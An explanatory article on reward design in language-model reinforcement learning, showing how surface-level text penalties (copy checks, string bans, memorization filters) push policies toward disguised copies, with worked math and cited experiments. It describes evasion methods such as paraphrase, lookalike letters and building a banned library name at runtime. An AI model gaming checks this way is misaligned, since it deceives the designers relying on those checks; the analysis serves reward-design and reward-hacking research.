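# How policies evade surface-level text constraints in reward functions

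## Text penalties in a reward function and the copying they are meant to stop

A text penalty is a term in a reward function that lowers a language model's reward when its output contains text the designer has ruled out, such as a sentence copied from a source document, a forbidden function call or the answer to a pupil's exercise. Developers use these penalties in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's outputs are scored and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The procedure that decides whether an output breaks the rule is called the check. The simplest kind, a surface check, looks only at characters, words or word sequences. A model can often produce an evasion, which is output that keeps the unwanted content but changes the wording so that the check doesn't detect it.

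Plagiarists were rewording copied text long before language models existed, and since 2009 researchers have run public competitions to measure how well software detects such copying. Much of what we know about disguised text comes from that work.

### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Two answers to the same prompt can differ, because the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities, and training makes use of the variation. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes like this:

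1. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt (64 in the original work).
2. The reward function gives each output a number.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the output's advantage.
4. An update to the model raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

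Suppose four summaries earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, and the advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The first two summaries become more likely and the last two less likely. An output with exactly average reward has an advantage of zero, and Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such an output does not lead the algorithm to change anything.

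GRPO compares each output only with the others in its group, so a penalty has an effect only when it differs between outputs. If a check flags all four summaries and subtracts the same amount from each score, the average drops by that amount and every advantage stays the same. Basic GRPO also gives every word of an output the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring output becomes more likely along with the rest of the text.

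Most training setups also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of the starting model. It differs from a text penalty because it limits how far the policy moves, whatever the text contains.

### Reward minus penalty

Most text penalties fit one formula:

R(x, y) = T(x, y) − λ · C(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, including any source document, and y is the output. T is the task reward, which measures how well the output does the job. C is the result of the check, either 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise, or a graded amount such as the share of words copied. The weight λ sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for a flag. With λ = 0.5, a flagged output with a task reward of 0.9 ends up with 0.4, less than an unflagged output with a task reward of 0.6.

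Perhaps the simplest example is in *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to rewrite search queries so that a search system finds better documents. Modern search systems already do well with the original query, so a policy can get a good reward by returning it unchanged. *SAGE* therefore subtracts a fixed amount p from the reward whenever the rewrite is identical to the query. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, 2026) does much the same for sentence simplification. It deducts 0.5 from a score between 0 and 1 when the output equals the source sentence, unless the human-written reference also left the sentence unchanged. As written, neither penalty applies if the output differs from the input by even one character.

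Some designers reward new wording instead of penalizing copying. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) rewards a summary for the share of its distinct n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that do not occur in the source. That share is one minus the share that does occur, so apart from an adjustment for length, the bonus is equivalent to a copying penalty.

A gate is stricter than a subtracted penalty because an output must pass it to earn any positive reward. Under a subtracted penalty, a violation may still be worthwhile if it gains more reward than the penalty removes. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write programs for graphics processors, uses a gate. It assigns −1 to a program if the check detects a disallowed library call, the same score as for a program that does not compile. A correct and legal program gets at least 1, plus a bonus for performance.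 But a gate relies on the same kind of check as a subtracted penalty, so it doesn't stop violations that the check misses.

### A summarizer, a code writer and a tutor

If a summarizer's source contains the sentence "The council will close the Mill Road library in June because repairs would cost more than a new building," a policy that returns it word for word has made a verbatim copy. The designer wants the model to pick out what matters and put it in its own words. A surface check measures something narrower, such as the copy share of a sentence, which *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of the sentence's words that lie inside verbatim matches of at least m words with the source. The output "Mill Road's library shuts in June, since mending it would cost more than building anew" shares at most four consecutive words with the source, "would cost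 more than". With m set to 5, its copy share is zero, though the policy has done little except swap words. An output like this, which keeps the content of its source and changes the wording, is a disguised copy.

The task reward in Pham and colleagues' setup gives policies a reason to copy. It is the share of an answer's sentences that a separate model classifies as supported by the source passages, and copied sentences almost always pass. Let s_c be the pass rate of copied sentences, s_a the pass rate of sentences the policy writes itself, and ρ (rho) the share of sentences it copies. The reward is then s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a), which rises with ρ whenever s_c > s_a. If the rates were 0.95 and 0.80, a fully copied answer would earn 0.15 more on average than one with no copying, and a copy penalty would have to outweigh that difference.

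A search for banned text can miss the copying it is meant to stop. For example, a developer might ask for an original sorting routine and forbid the library "fastsort", which already contains one. If the check only searches the program for the string "fastsort", a program that joins "fast" and "sort" while it runs can call the library's routine undetected. *Kevin* (2025) describes a real ban of this kind. A model had to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and it sometimes copied the reference version written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The copy counted as a correct answer, so the developers gave a reward of 0 to any kernel whose text contained "torch.nn" or "torch.nn.functional".

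With a tutor, even stating the rule is hard. Suppose a pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 20, and the designer wants the pupil to do the work. The tutor must then avoid leakage, which means giving away the answer in any form. A search for "x = 5" misses both "x is five" and "take 5 from 20 and divide by 3", which leaves the pupil only arithmetic. A search for a bare 5 would flag the tutor for reading the equation aloud. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) bars the tutor from handing over the solution verbatim or "by reducing the remaining work to a triviality". No string search can apply that rule, so a language model acts as judge, reading the transcript and deciding whether the tutor broke it, and the verdict serves as a gate. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) keeps the subtractive form for its tutor, with an adjustable λ.

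### Degrees of disguise

Plagiarism research commonly classifies copies by how much they differ from the source. *Academic Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp, 2019), a review of 239 papers, orders the forms of plagiarism by what the copy preserves: the characters, the sentence structure, the meaning, or only the ideas. *Plagiarism types and detection methods* (Amirzhanov, Turan and Makhmutova, 2025) uses similar categories: verbatim, paraphrased, translated and idea-based.

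| Form | Example | What a surface check can still match |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The old bridge closed in March because the river had weakened its piers. | Everything |
| Word substitution | The ancient bridge shut in March because the river had undermined its supports. | One run of six words, and the word order |
| Restructured paraphrase | Erosion by the river left the piers too weak, so in March the town shut the crossing. | Scattered words: river, piers, March |
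| Translation | El viejo puente cerró en marzo porque el río había debilitado sus pilares. | Nothing here; names and figures in a longer text |
| Reuse of ideas or structure | A new article that makes the source's argument, point by point, in fresh sentences | Little beyond the vocabulary of the topic |

Substituting words breaks up long matches before short ones. The original sentence has 13 words and so 11 overlapping three-word sequences. Four of these survive in the second row, but a check for seven consecutive matching words finds nothing there. The paraphrase in the third row shares no three-word sequence with the original. The single words they still share would appear in any honest report about the bridge, so a check sensitive enough to flag them would flag the honest report too.

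Translation removes even those words. Foltýnek and colleagues put it on the same level as paraphrase, since both preserve meaning but change the words and syntax, so the order of those two rows is only for convenience. The two can also be combined in back-translation, which takes a text into another language and back again. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) counts this as a kind of paraphrase. According to the same paper, the reuse of ideas is so hard to detect because little similarity of words or syntax remains.

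What Foltýnek and colleagues call technical disguise does not fit the scale well. The plagiarist keeps the wording but replaces some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". A reader notices no change, but a computer stores the two letters as different characters, so an exact comparison fails.

The scale also assumes a source passage of some length. A forbidden name or a numerical answer gives a check much less text to match. For example, "Fastsort" is one word, so replacing it removes all the evidence.

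### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a check for copying works. Recall is the share of copied passages that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are copied. If four of ten passages are copied, and the check flags two of those and one original, its recall is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, and its precision is 2 out of 3, or 67 percent. Lowering the threshold might make the check flag all four copies along with three originals, which would raise recall to 100 percent and lower precision to 4 out of 7, or 57 percent.

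A copy that the penalty misses keeps its full reward, while original text that it wrongly flags loses reward it deserved, and the update pushes the policy away from honest text.

A single recall figure also depends on the mixture of cases behind it. If the two copies the check found were verbatim and the two it missed were paraphrases, its recall was 100 percent on verbatim copies and zero on paraphrases. Potthast, Stein and colleagues (2010), in *An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection*, built a test collection of 68,558 plagiarism cases, of which 40 percent are undisguised and 14 percent are translations, so an overall score on it is a poor measure of performance on any one kind. They also count characters instead of whole passages, which gives a detector partial credit for finding part of a copy. Their micro-averaged scores pool the characters of all cases, which favours detectors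 that find long passages, while their macro-averaged scores give each case equal weight.

### Static tests and optimization pressure

Collections like these support a static test, in which the producer of the disguised text did not train against the check. Potthast and colleagues generated most of their disguises by program, by shuffling words or inserting synonyms, and paid 907 online workers to reword another 4,000 passages while keeping their meaning. Fifteen years later, for a revival of the same competition, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, had three language models paraphrase paragraphs from scientific articles. In one prompt, they told the models to keep the overlap in wording as small as possible. None of the programs, workers or models got to test a version on the detector and revise it based on the result.

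A policy in training receives the check's verdict as reward after every output. Repeated updates favour whatever outputs score well, including those the check misses, and this effect is called optimization pressure. If a check catches 90 of 100 disguised copies in a static test, outputs like the ten it misses keep their full reward in training. When that reward is above the group's average, these outputs gain a positive advantage and become more common in the next round. The check's recall on the policy's new outputs can therefore fall well below 90 percent, even though the check has not changed.

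*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that a reward model, which is trained to score outputs, may have misleading accuracy on a fixed benchmark. During policy training it scores only the current policy's outputs, which may look different from the benchmark's texts. *DeepSeekMath* addresses the same problem by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10 percent of older data.

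Testing on fresh prompts does not solve this problem. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, from over-optimization, where the model does improve on the measured score but a higher score no longer reflects progress toward the true goal. A policy that has learned to evade a copy check by paraphrasing will do the same on new documents and still earn a high reward.

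Human plagiarists also adapt, but slowly. Foltýnek and colleagues report that better detection led to more contract cheating, in which a student pays someone else to write an original text. The competition data don't include any of this adaptation.

Detection results are useful to reward designers, but low recall is more informative than high recall. If a check misses ordinary paraphrases, writers can evade it without practicing against it, and so can a policy that is able to paraphrase. High recall shows only that the check caught most of what one set of writers tried. Low recall doesn't mean that a policy will learn to evade the check, because the policy has to produce an evasion at least once before an update can reinforce it, the evasion has to do well on the task reward, and an honest output may score better. To find out whether a policy will learn to evade the check, someone has to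 train one with the penalty in place and then assess the content of its outputs by some means other than the check.

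## Why a penalty on wording moves a policy to other wording

A designer can calculate part of a text penalty's effect before training by finding the policy that maximizes the training objective. Real runs don't always reach that policy, but it shows which way the reward moves them.

### The highest-scoring policy

With a KL penalty in place, training maximizes the average reward minus a weight β times the policy's KL divergence (its drift) from the starting model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for output y and π(y) the new policy's. The quantity to maximize is

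J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Both sums are over all possible outputs. As in the previous section, R(y) = T(y) − λ·C(y) is the task reward minus the text penalty. We find the maximum in three steps.

1. Combine the two sums into one: J(π) = −β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)] ).
2. The products in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Call their total Z and divide each by it. The result is a policy, π*.
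3. Rewritten with π*, the objective is J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π = π*.

The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( (T(y) − λ·C(y)) / β ) / Z

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a rule for updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The result itself is older. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on it, using the fact that Z cancels when one compares two outputs for the same prompt. The same cancellation shows what a text penalty can't do. For any outputs a and b that the check leaves unflagged, C is zero, and

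π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp( (T(a) − T(b)) / β )

This ratio does not contain the penalty weight λ. If a is a disguised copy that the check misses and b is honest work, their relative frequency depends on the starting model, the task rewards and β. A larger penalty moves more probability from flagged outputs to unflagged ones but keeps the unflagged ones in the same proportions, so honest work does not become more likely relative to the disguised copy.

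An outright ban is the extreme case. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. In the target distribution, strings with a curse have probability zero, and the probabilities of all other strings are scaled up by the same factor. A developer could get the same distribution by sampling from the original model and discarding every output that contains a curse. If the filter doesn't recognize a curse spelled with an asterisk, that spelling becomes slightly more common, as do polite sentences.

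### A worked example

Suppose a summarizer can produce a verbatim copy, a disguised copy or honest work. Both copies earn a task reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.5, perhaps because a model that grades whether the source supports the summary passes copied sentences more often. Let β be 0.25.

| Output | Starting model | Task reward | Optimum with no penalty | Optimum with λ = 2 on verbatim copies |
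|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 60% | 1 | 81% | 0.1% |
| Disguised copy | 10% | 1 | 13.5% | 71% |
| Honest work | 30% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 29% |

The fourth column gives each starting probability multiplied by exp(T/β), then divided by the sum of the products. The factor exp(T/β) is e⁴, or about 54.6, for the copies and e², or about 7.4, for honest work, so the products are 32.8, 5.5 and 2.2. The penalty lowers the verbatim copy's reward to −1, which reduces its product to 0.011 and leaves the other two unchanged.

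With the penalty, disguised copies and honest work both become 5.3 times as common, so the ratio stays at about 2.5 disguised copies for every honest output. A designer who looked only at the check's results would see violations fall from 81 percent to 0.1 percent, but total copying, disguised or not, falls only from 94.5 percent to 71 percent.

The task reward does change the balance between disguised copies and honest work. If honest work also earned 1, it would make up 75 percent of the outputs under the same penalty, because the starting model produces it three times as often as disguised copies. Lowering β increases the share of disguised copies, since it magnifies any difference in reward. At β = 0.1, with the original rewards, 98 percent of the outputs are disguised copies.

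### Random and predictable misses

So far the check has missed every disguised copy. Suppose its recall on disguised copies rises to 50 percent. The effect depends on which half it catches.

If the check catches each disguised copy with a probability of one half, no wording is safer than another. A disguised copy earns 1 when it is missed and −1 when it is caught, for an average of 0, which is less than the 0.5 for honest work. The formula uses this average because training maximizes average reward, and disguised copies fall to about 4 percent of outputs.

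But suppose the check always catches one half of the disguised copies, say those that keep the source's word order, and never catches the other half. The copies it misses still get the full reward of 1, so training shifts probability to them from the copies it catches, and disguised copying stays near 55 percent.

| Disguised copies the check catches | Disguised share of outputs, λ = 2 | Disguised share of outputs, λ = 10 |
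|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| The same half every time | 55% | 55% |
| The same 90 percent every time | 20% | 20% |
| 10 percent, at random | 52% | 4% |
| Half, at random | 4% | Under 0.1% |

If λ is large enough, a check that catches a random one in ten disguised copies works better than one that catches nine in ten but misses the rest predictably. Average recall is therefore a worse predictor of the outcome of training than whether the policy can learn where the misses are. However, if a check also flags honest work at random, the large λ now takes ten points from that work each time.

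Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the distinction in training. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. The experiment had no text penalty, but a wrong answer that the checker accepts is like a copy that a penalty misses, because both keep a reward they should have lost.

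Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent slowed training but had little effect on final performance, whereas systematic acceptance of wrong answers did lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", only 0.6 percent of answers were correct, compared with 85.6 percent with an exact checker. With "Certainly" as the trigger word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the coin-toss case above.

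With "python" as the trigger word, the models learned to write Python-like code and then state an arbitrary number, rather than just insert the word into an otherwise normal answer. With "Certainly", they mostly kept reasoning correctly after the opening word, which is why that run only levelled off. A policy that evades a copy check might similarly adopt a whole style of writing that tends to pass, with unintended effects on quality.

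Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a particular formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as models trained with an exact checker. A policy may likewise recover when a copy check wrongly flags honest text, as long as it has another honest way to say the same thing.

Most checks on wording make predictable errors. A search for matching word sequences, for example, always gives the same text the same verdict, and word substitution gets past it on any document. Even a deterministic check gives a policy a general method of evasion only if the check's misses share a feature that the policy can reproduce on new prompts. Gupta and Joshi separate errors that a policy can trigger from errors tied to particular inputs, which it can't bring about by writing differently. *When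 the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a natural source of persistent errors, the test suites that developers already use to score programs, where wrong acceptances are tied to particular tasks.

### Whether this is reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the designer's intended standard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with the proxy reward used in training. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

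In the worked example, let the true reward be 1 for honest work and 0 for any copy, and let the penalized reward be the proxy. A policy that always does honest work averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while a policy that always writes unflagged disguised copies averages 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. This pair of reward functions is therefore hackable for any value of λ.

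Almost every pair of reward functions is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues: when the set of possible policies is rich enough, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that still gives a copy more reward than honest work meets neither condition. However, hackability means only that hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about how training proceeds, because its results are hard to predict and often fall short of the optimum.

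*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test for reward hacking that applies when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. A policy trained on that proxy counts as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the starting policy's. The example with λ = 2 on verbatim copies barely counts, because honest work falls from 30 percent to 29. If the check also catches the same half of the disguised copies every time, honest work rises to 45 percent, and the policy no longer counts as reward hacking even though 55 percent of its outputs are disguised copies. The test therefore doesn't show whether a penalty stopped the copying, and a designer who wants to know that still has to count the copies.

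### How an evasion spreads, and when it can't

The formula describes an end state, and a policy approaches it through many small updates. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive what happens to any trait of a model's outputs in one such update. Let s(y) be the amount of the trait in output y, and let ω(y) be the output's new probability divided by its old one. If scores stay fixed,

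change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation and use it to track how a characteristic spreads through a population. In the worked example, let s be 1 for a disguised copy and 0 for everything else. Between the starting model and the penalized optimum, ω is about 7.1 for disguised copies, 0.96 for honest work and 0.002 for verbatim copies. The covariance comes to 0.61, exactly the rise from 10 percent to 71.

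Disguise spreads here even though no term in the reward refers to it. Soubki and colleagues call this kind of trait a hitchhiker, and they produced one in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. When only 10 or 25 percent were right, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

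Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also addresses why some traits become more common in training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes so that researchers can compare and test explanations they have mostly argued about in words.

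To counter an unwanted hitchhiker, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times its trait score from the reward. This is another text penalty, with the same weakness. If the score detects only verbatim copying but the unwanted trait is copying in general, the penalty pushes the policy toward disguised copies, as in the example.

An evasion can't spread if no output has the trait, because s is then zero everywhere, so the covariance and the resulting change are zero too. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A trait that would correlate with high reward stays at zero if none of the available actions shows it.

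A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the number of outputs a run samples limits which evasions training can find. Suppose a model produces some evasion once in a million outputs. A run with 10,000 groups of 64 outputs will contain 0.64 of them on average, and may well contain none. The formula doesn't include this limit. If that evasion earned 1 more than every other output and β were 0.05, the formula would multiply its probability relative to the others by e²⁰, about 485 million. The evasion would then make up more than 99 percent of the optimum, even though training might never sample it.

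How much protection this gives depends on the disguise. Language models often paraphrase, so a policy under a copy penalty will probably produce some paraphrased copies in its first few groups. Swapping Latin letters for Cyrillic lookalikes is rare in ordinary text, and a policy might never produce it. A small model may be unable to translate, or may translate so badly that its task reward falls.

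Evasion being rare at first is weak protection on its own. In one setting studied by Egashira and colleagues, the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, but the policy soon learned to produce more of the kind it accepted, which led to complete collapse. Whether a run collapses also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with rewards from a judge in which 5 of 10 runs on the same mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single run without evasion is therefore limited evidence that the reward is safe.

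### Runs without a KL term and runs that stop early

Many developers leave out the KL term. One team, for example, set the KL coefficient β to zero when training a model to write graphics kernels. The formula divides by β, so it no longer applies. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. In the worked example with λ = 2 on verbatim copies, every output would be a disguised copy.

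Without the KL term, it matters more whether the check misses disguised copies at random or predictably. If it catches a random half of them, honest work has the highest average reward and the policy ends up producing only honest work. If it always misses the same half, the policy ends up producing only those copies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, whose effect a KL term counteracts without removing the cause. In a model of training with noisy rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a KL term of any strength keeps the policy from producing only bad outputs, though it can come arbitrarily close when β is very small.

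Most runs also end before they reach any optimum. Stopping early limits how far the policy moves, as a KL penalty does, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a given KL distance. A larger β can therefore roughly approximate a shorter run. With β = 1 and λ = 2 on verbatim copies, the example gives 22 percent verbatim copies, 28 percent disguised copies and 50 percent honest work. With the earlier β of 0.25, honest work was 29 percent.

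Honest work thus rises from 30 percent to about 50 percent and then falls. At first, most of the probability that verbatim copies lose goes to honest work, because it starts out three times as common as disguised copies. Later, the higher task reward of disguised copies outweighs honest work's larger initial share. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar curve from earlier experiments, in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then fell while the proxy kept rising. An evaluator who tested the policy near the peak would find more honest work than at the start, but further training on the same reward would undo the gain.

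## Bans on exact strings

An exact-string check flags any output that contains a string on its list. Its misses are predictable, so a policy can learn to exploit them. How much it misses depends on small design choices, such as whether it ignores capitalization or extra spaces.

### What counts as a match

The ban list can hold words, phrases or patterns. A pattern can match many different strings. For example, *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns that match "it's not X, it's Y", whatever X and Y are, to try to remove phrases that language models overuse.

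The check can compare characters or tokens, which are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Banning tokens can block too much. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", a simple ban on the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. When Paech and colleagues banned tokens this way for a list of 8,000 patterns, the model's writing quality fell from about 68 out of 100 to 28. A token ban can also miss a forbidden word. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) describe a model that put a quotation mark in front of a forbidden Czech word. The mark changed how the word split into tokens, so it no longer matched the ban.

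Searching the characters of the finished text avoids both problems but requires a rule for where words begin and end. The *Antislop* software ignores case and counts a match only if there is no letter directly before or after it, so a ban on "cat" doesn't block "cation".

The designer also has to choose between a fixed penalty per output and one per match. An output with three banned phrases loses 0.5 if the penalty is 0.5 per output, and 1.5 if it is 0.5 per match. The difference matters most early in training. If every output in a GRPO group contains at least one banned phrase, a penalty per output lowers all the rewards equally and has no effect, while a penalty per match still favours the outputs with fewer. However, long outputs tend to contain more matches, so a penalty per match also pushes the policy toward shorter answers.

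### Normalizing text before the comparison

Suppose a developer bans the phrase "guaranteed return" from a financial assistant's output. Many small changes to the phrase would get it past a search for the exact string. Normalization undoes some of these changes by converting the banned phrase and a copy of the output to a standard form before comparing them.

| Change | Example | What restores the match |
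|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Guaranteed Return | Convert everything to lower case |
| Spacing | Two spaces between the words | Reduce each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to one space |
| Punctuation | guaranteed-return | Replace punctuation with spaces |
| Word form | guarantee returns | Reduce each word to its stem |
| Lookalike letter | guаranteed return, with a Cyrillic "а" | Convert lookalikes to one letter |
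| Synonym | assured profit | Nothing |
| Description | You can't lose money on this | Nothing |
| Reference | The promise on the brochure's cover holds for you too | Nothing |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines normal forms that merge variants of one character, such as full-width and ordinary letters. These forms don't merge the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a", because the two are different letters. A developer who wants to treat them as the same has to add a table of lookalikes. The developer also has to delete invisible characters, such as the zero-width space.

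Each step raises recall but can lower precision. Lowercasing merges "US" with "us", and common stemming programs reduce "universe" and "university" to the same stem. None of these steps helps with the last three rows, where the output doesn't contain the phrase in any spelling. A developer can add "assured profit" to the list, but can't list every way to describe or refer to a promise.

Jon and colleagues measured how often a forbidden word comes back in another form in translation from English to Czech, where most words change their endings with grammar. Their model had learned from examples to avoid any words listed after the source sentence. They had it translate a test set, listed the words in each translation that a human translator hadn't used, and had it translate again with those words forbidden.

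An exact comparison found 9 percent of the forbidden words in the new translations. When Jon and colleagues compared dictionary forms, they found 34 percent, so about a quarter of the forbidden words appeared in a form that the exact comparison missed. In one sentence, the model used four of eight forbidden words with new endings and respelled another, "diskusi", as "diskuzi". The training examples may have encouraged this, since they forbade only the exact form, and the correct translation could contain another form of the same word.

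They then trained a second model on lists of stems. The gap between the two measures narrowed from 25 points to 17, which they count as a partial success. But it narrowed only because more of the forbidden words returned unchanged, and the share that returned in any form rose from 34 percent to 39. This experiment put the stems in the model's instructions. A penalty would instead check the model's output for stems, which would flag most of the changed endings.

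### A penalty for returning the original query

The penalty in *SAGE*, the query rewriter, applies only when the whole output matches the user's query, which makes it about the narrowest exact-string rule possible. Wang and colleagues added it after reproducing earlier systems, in which the policy often learned to copy the query. They attribute the copying to the good scores of the original queries and to an earlier prompt that told the model to keep a query if it couldn't find a better one. Many search systems had also trained on the same benchmarks, which made them so sensitive to phrasing that even a sensible rewording could lower the score sharply.

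A policy can avoid a penalty for copying the original query exactly by adding a question mark. Original queries in HotpotQA, one of the test sets, score 0.663 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the search system ranks relevant documents. With a penalty of 0.05, an exact copy of an average query receives a reward of 0.613, while a copy with a question mark receives about 0.663 if the search system treats the two alike. The reward therefore favors this kind of change when rewording lowers the score but changes to capitals or final punctuation don't.

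Wang and colleagues compared three setups on HotpotQA, with a penalty of 0.02 in the third:

| Setup | Queries changed | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that advises keeping a good query | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Same prompt, plus the penalty | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new prompt eliminated most of the exact copies, and the penalty removed nearly all the rest but slightly lowered the search score. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the original queries were already the best available, so forcing a change made them worse.

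The paper doesn't report how much the changed queries differ from the originals. A query with an added comma counts as changed just like a complete rewrite, so a policy that evaded the rule every time would also score nearly 100 percent on this measure. The average search score of 0.692 is some evidence that the policy didn't evade the rule every time. Trivial near-copies would score about 0.663, like the originals, so at least some rewrites found better documents. Many of the other outputs could still be near-copies.

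### Filters that block memorized text

Researchers have measured near-copies more closely in work on memorization, where a language model reproduces passages from its training data. By 2022, the code assistant GitHub Copilot let users block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a filter keeps training text out of a model's output. Copilot's training data wasn't public, so they built their own filter, MemFree, for GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data.

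MemFree acts while the model writes, and no reward or training is involved. It works like this:

1. A program collects every sequence of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the training data.
2. It stores them in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each sequence, several formulas compute positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1.
3. Whenever the model proposes a token, the program looks up the sequence made of that token and the nine before it. If any of its bits is 0, the sequence isn't in the store. If all are 1, the program treats it as a match.
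4. After a match, the program rules out the proposed token, and the model takes its next choice.

The filter never misses a stored sequence, but it wrongly blocks about 1 percent of other sequences because their bits happen to be 1. Allowing these errors keeps the filter to 1.6 gigabytes for 825 gigabytes of training text.

Ippolito and colleagues gave the models 50-token openings from the training data and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the true continuation. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word without the filter and only 4 with it. Those four each occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the filter didn't contain them.

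The researchers measured approximate copying with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share. They counted an output as memorized if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. The filter made exact copies about 3,000 times rarer, but BLEU stayed near 0.6 for models of every size, so the typical output still had much of its source's wording. Some outputs moved closer to the source with the filter on, though the score rose by more than 0.1 in only 0.16 percent of cases.

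So much text survived because changing one token breaks every ten-token sequence that contains it. Five evenly spaced changes are enough to get a 50-token passage through the filter with 90 percent of its tokens intact. Most outputs in the experiment needed fewer than five. The changes included misspellings, different punctuation or spacing, and "&" in place of "and". GPT-Neo had never trained against the filter. When the filter blocked the most likely token, the model used the next most likely one and often returned immediately to the memorized passage.

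Users can also cause such changes by accident. Ippolito and colleagues gave one version of GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source licences, and it continued 30 of them nearly word for word. When they doubled the spaces in the openings, it continued 25 and kept the double spaces. When they put the openings in capitals, it continued 13. Normalization would undo these changes, but not the misspellings or the ampersand.

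### Later measurements of near-verbatim copying

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested MemFree, a filter of this kind, and reports that it often just splits a long match into several shorter ones, and that different spacing before commas can be enough to evade it. In one news article, the filter changed "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" to "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season", which introduced an error without preventing the copying.

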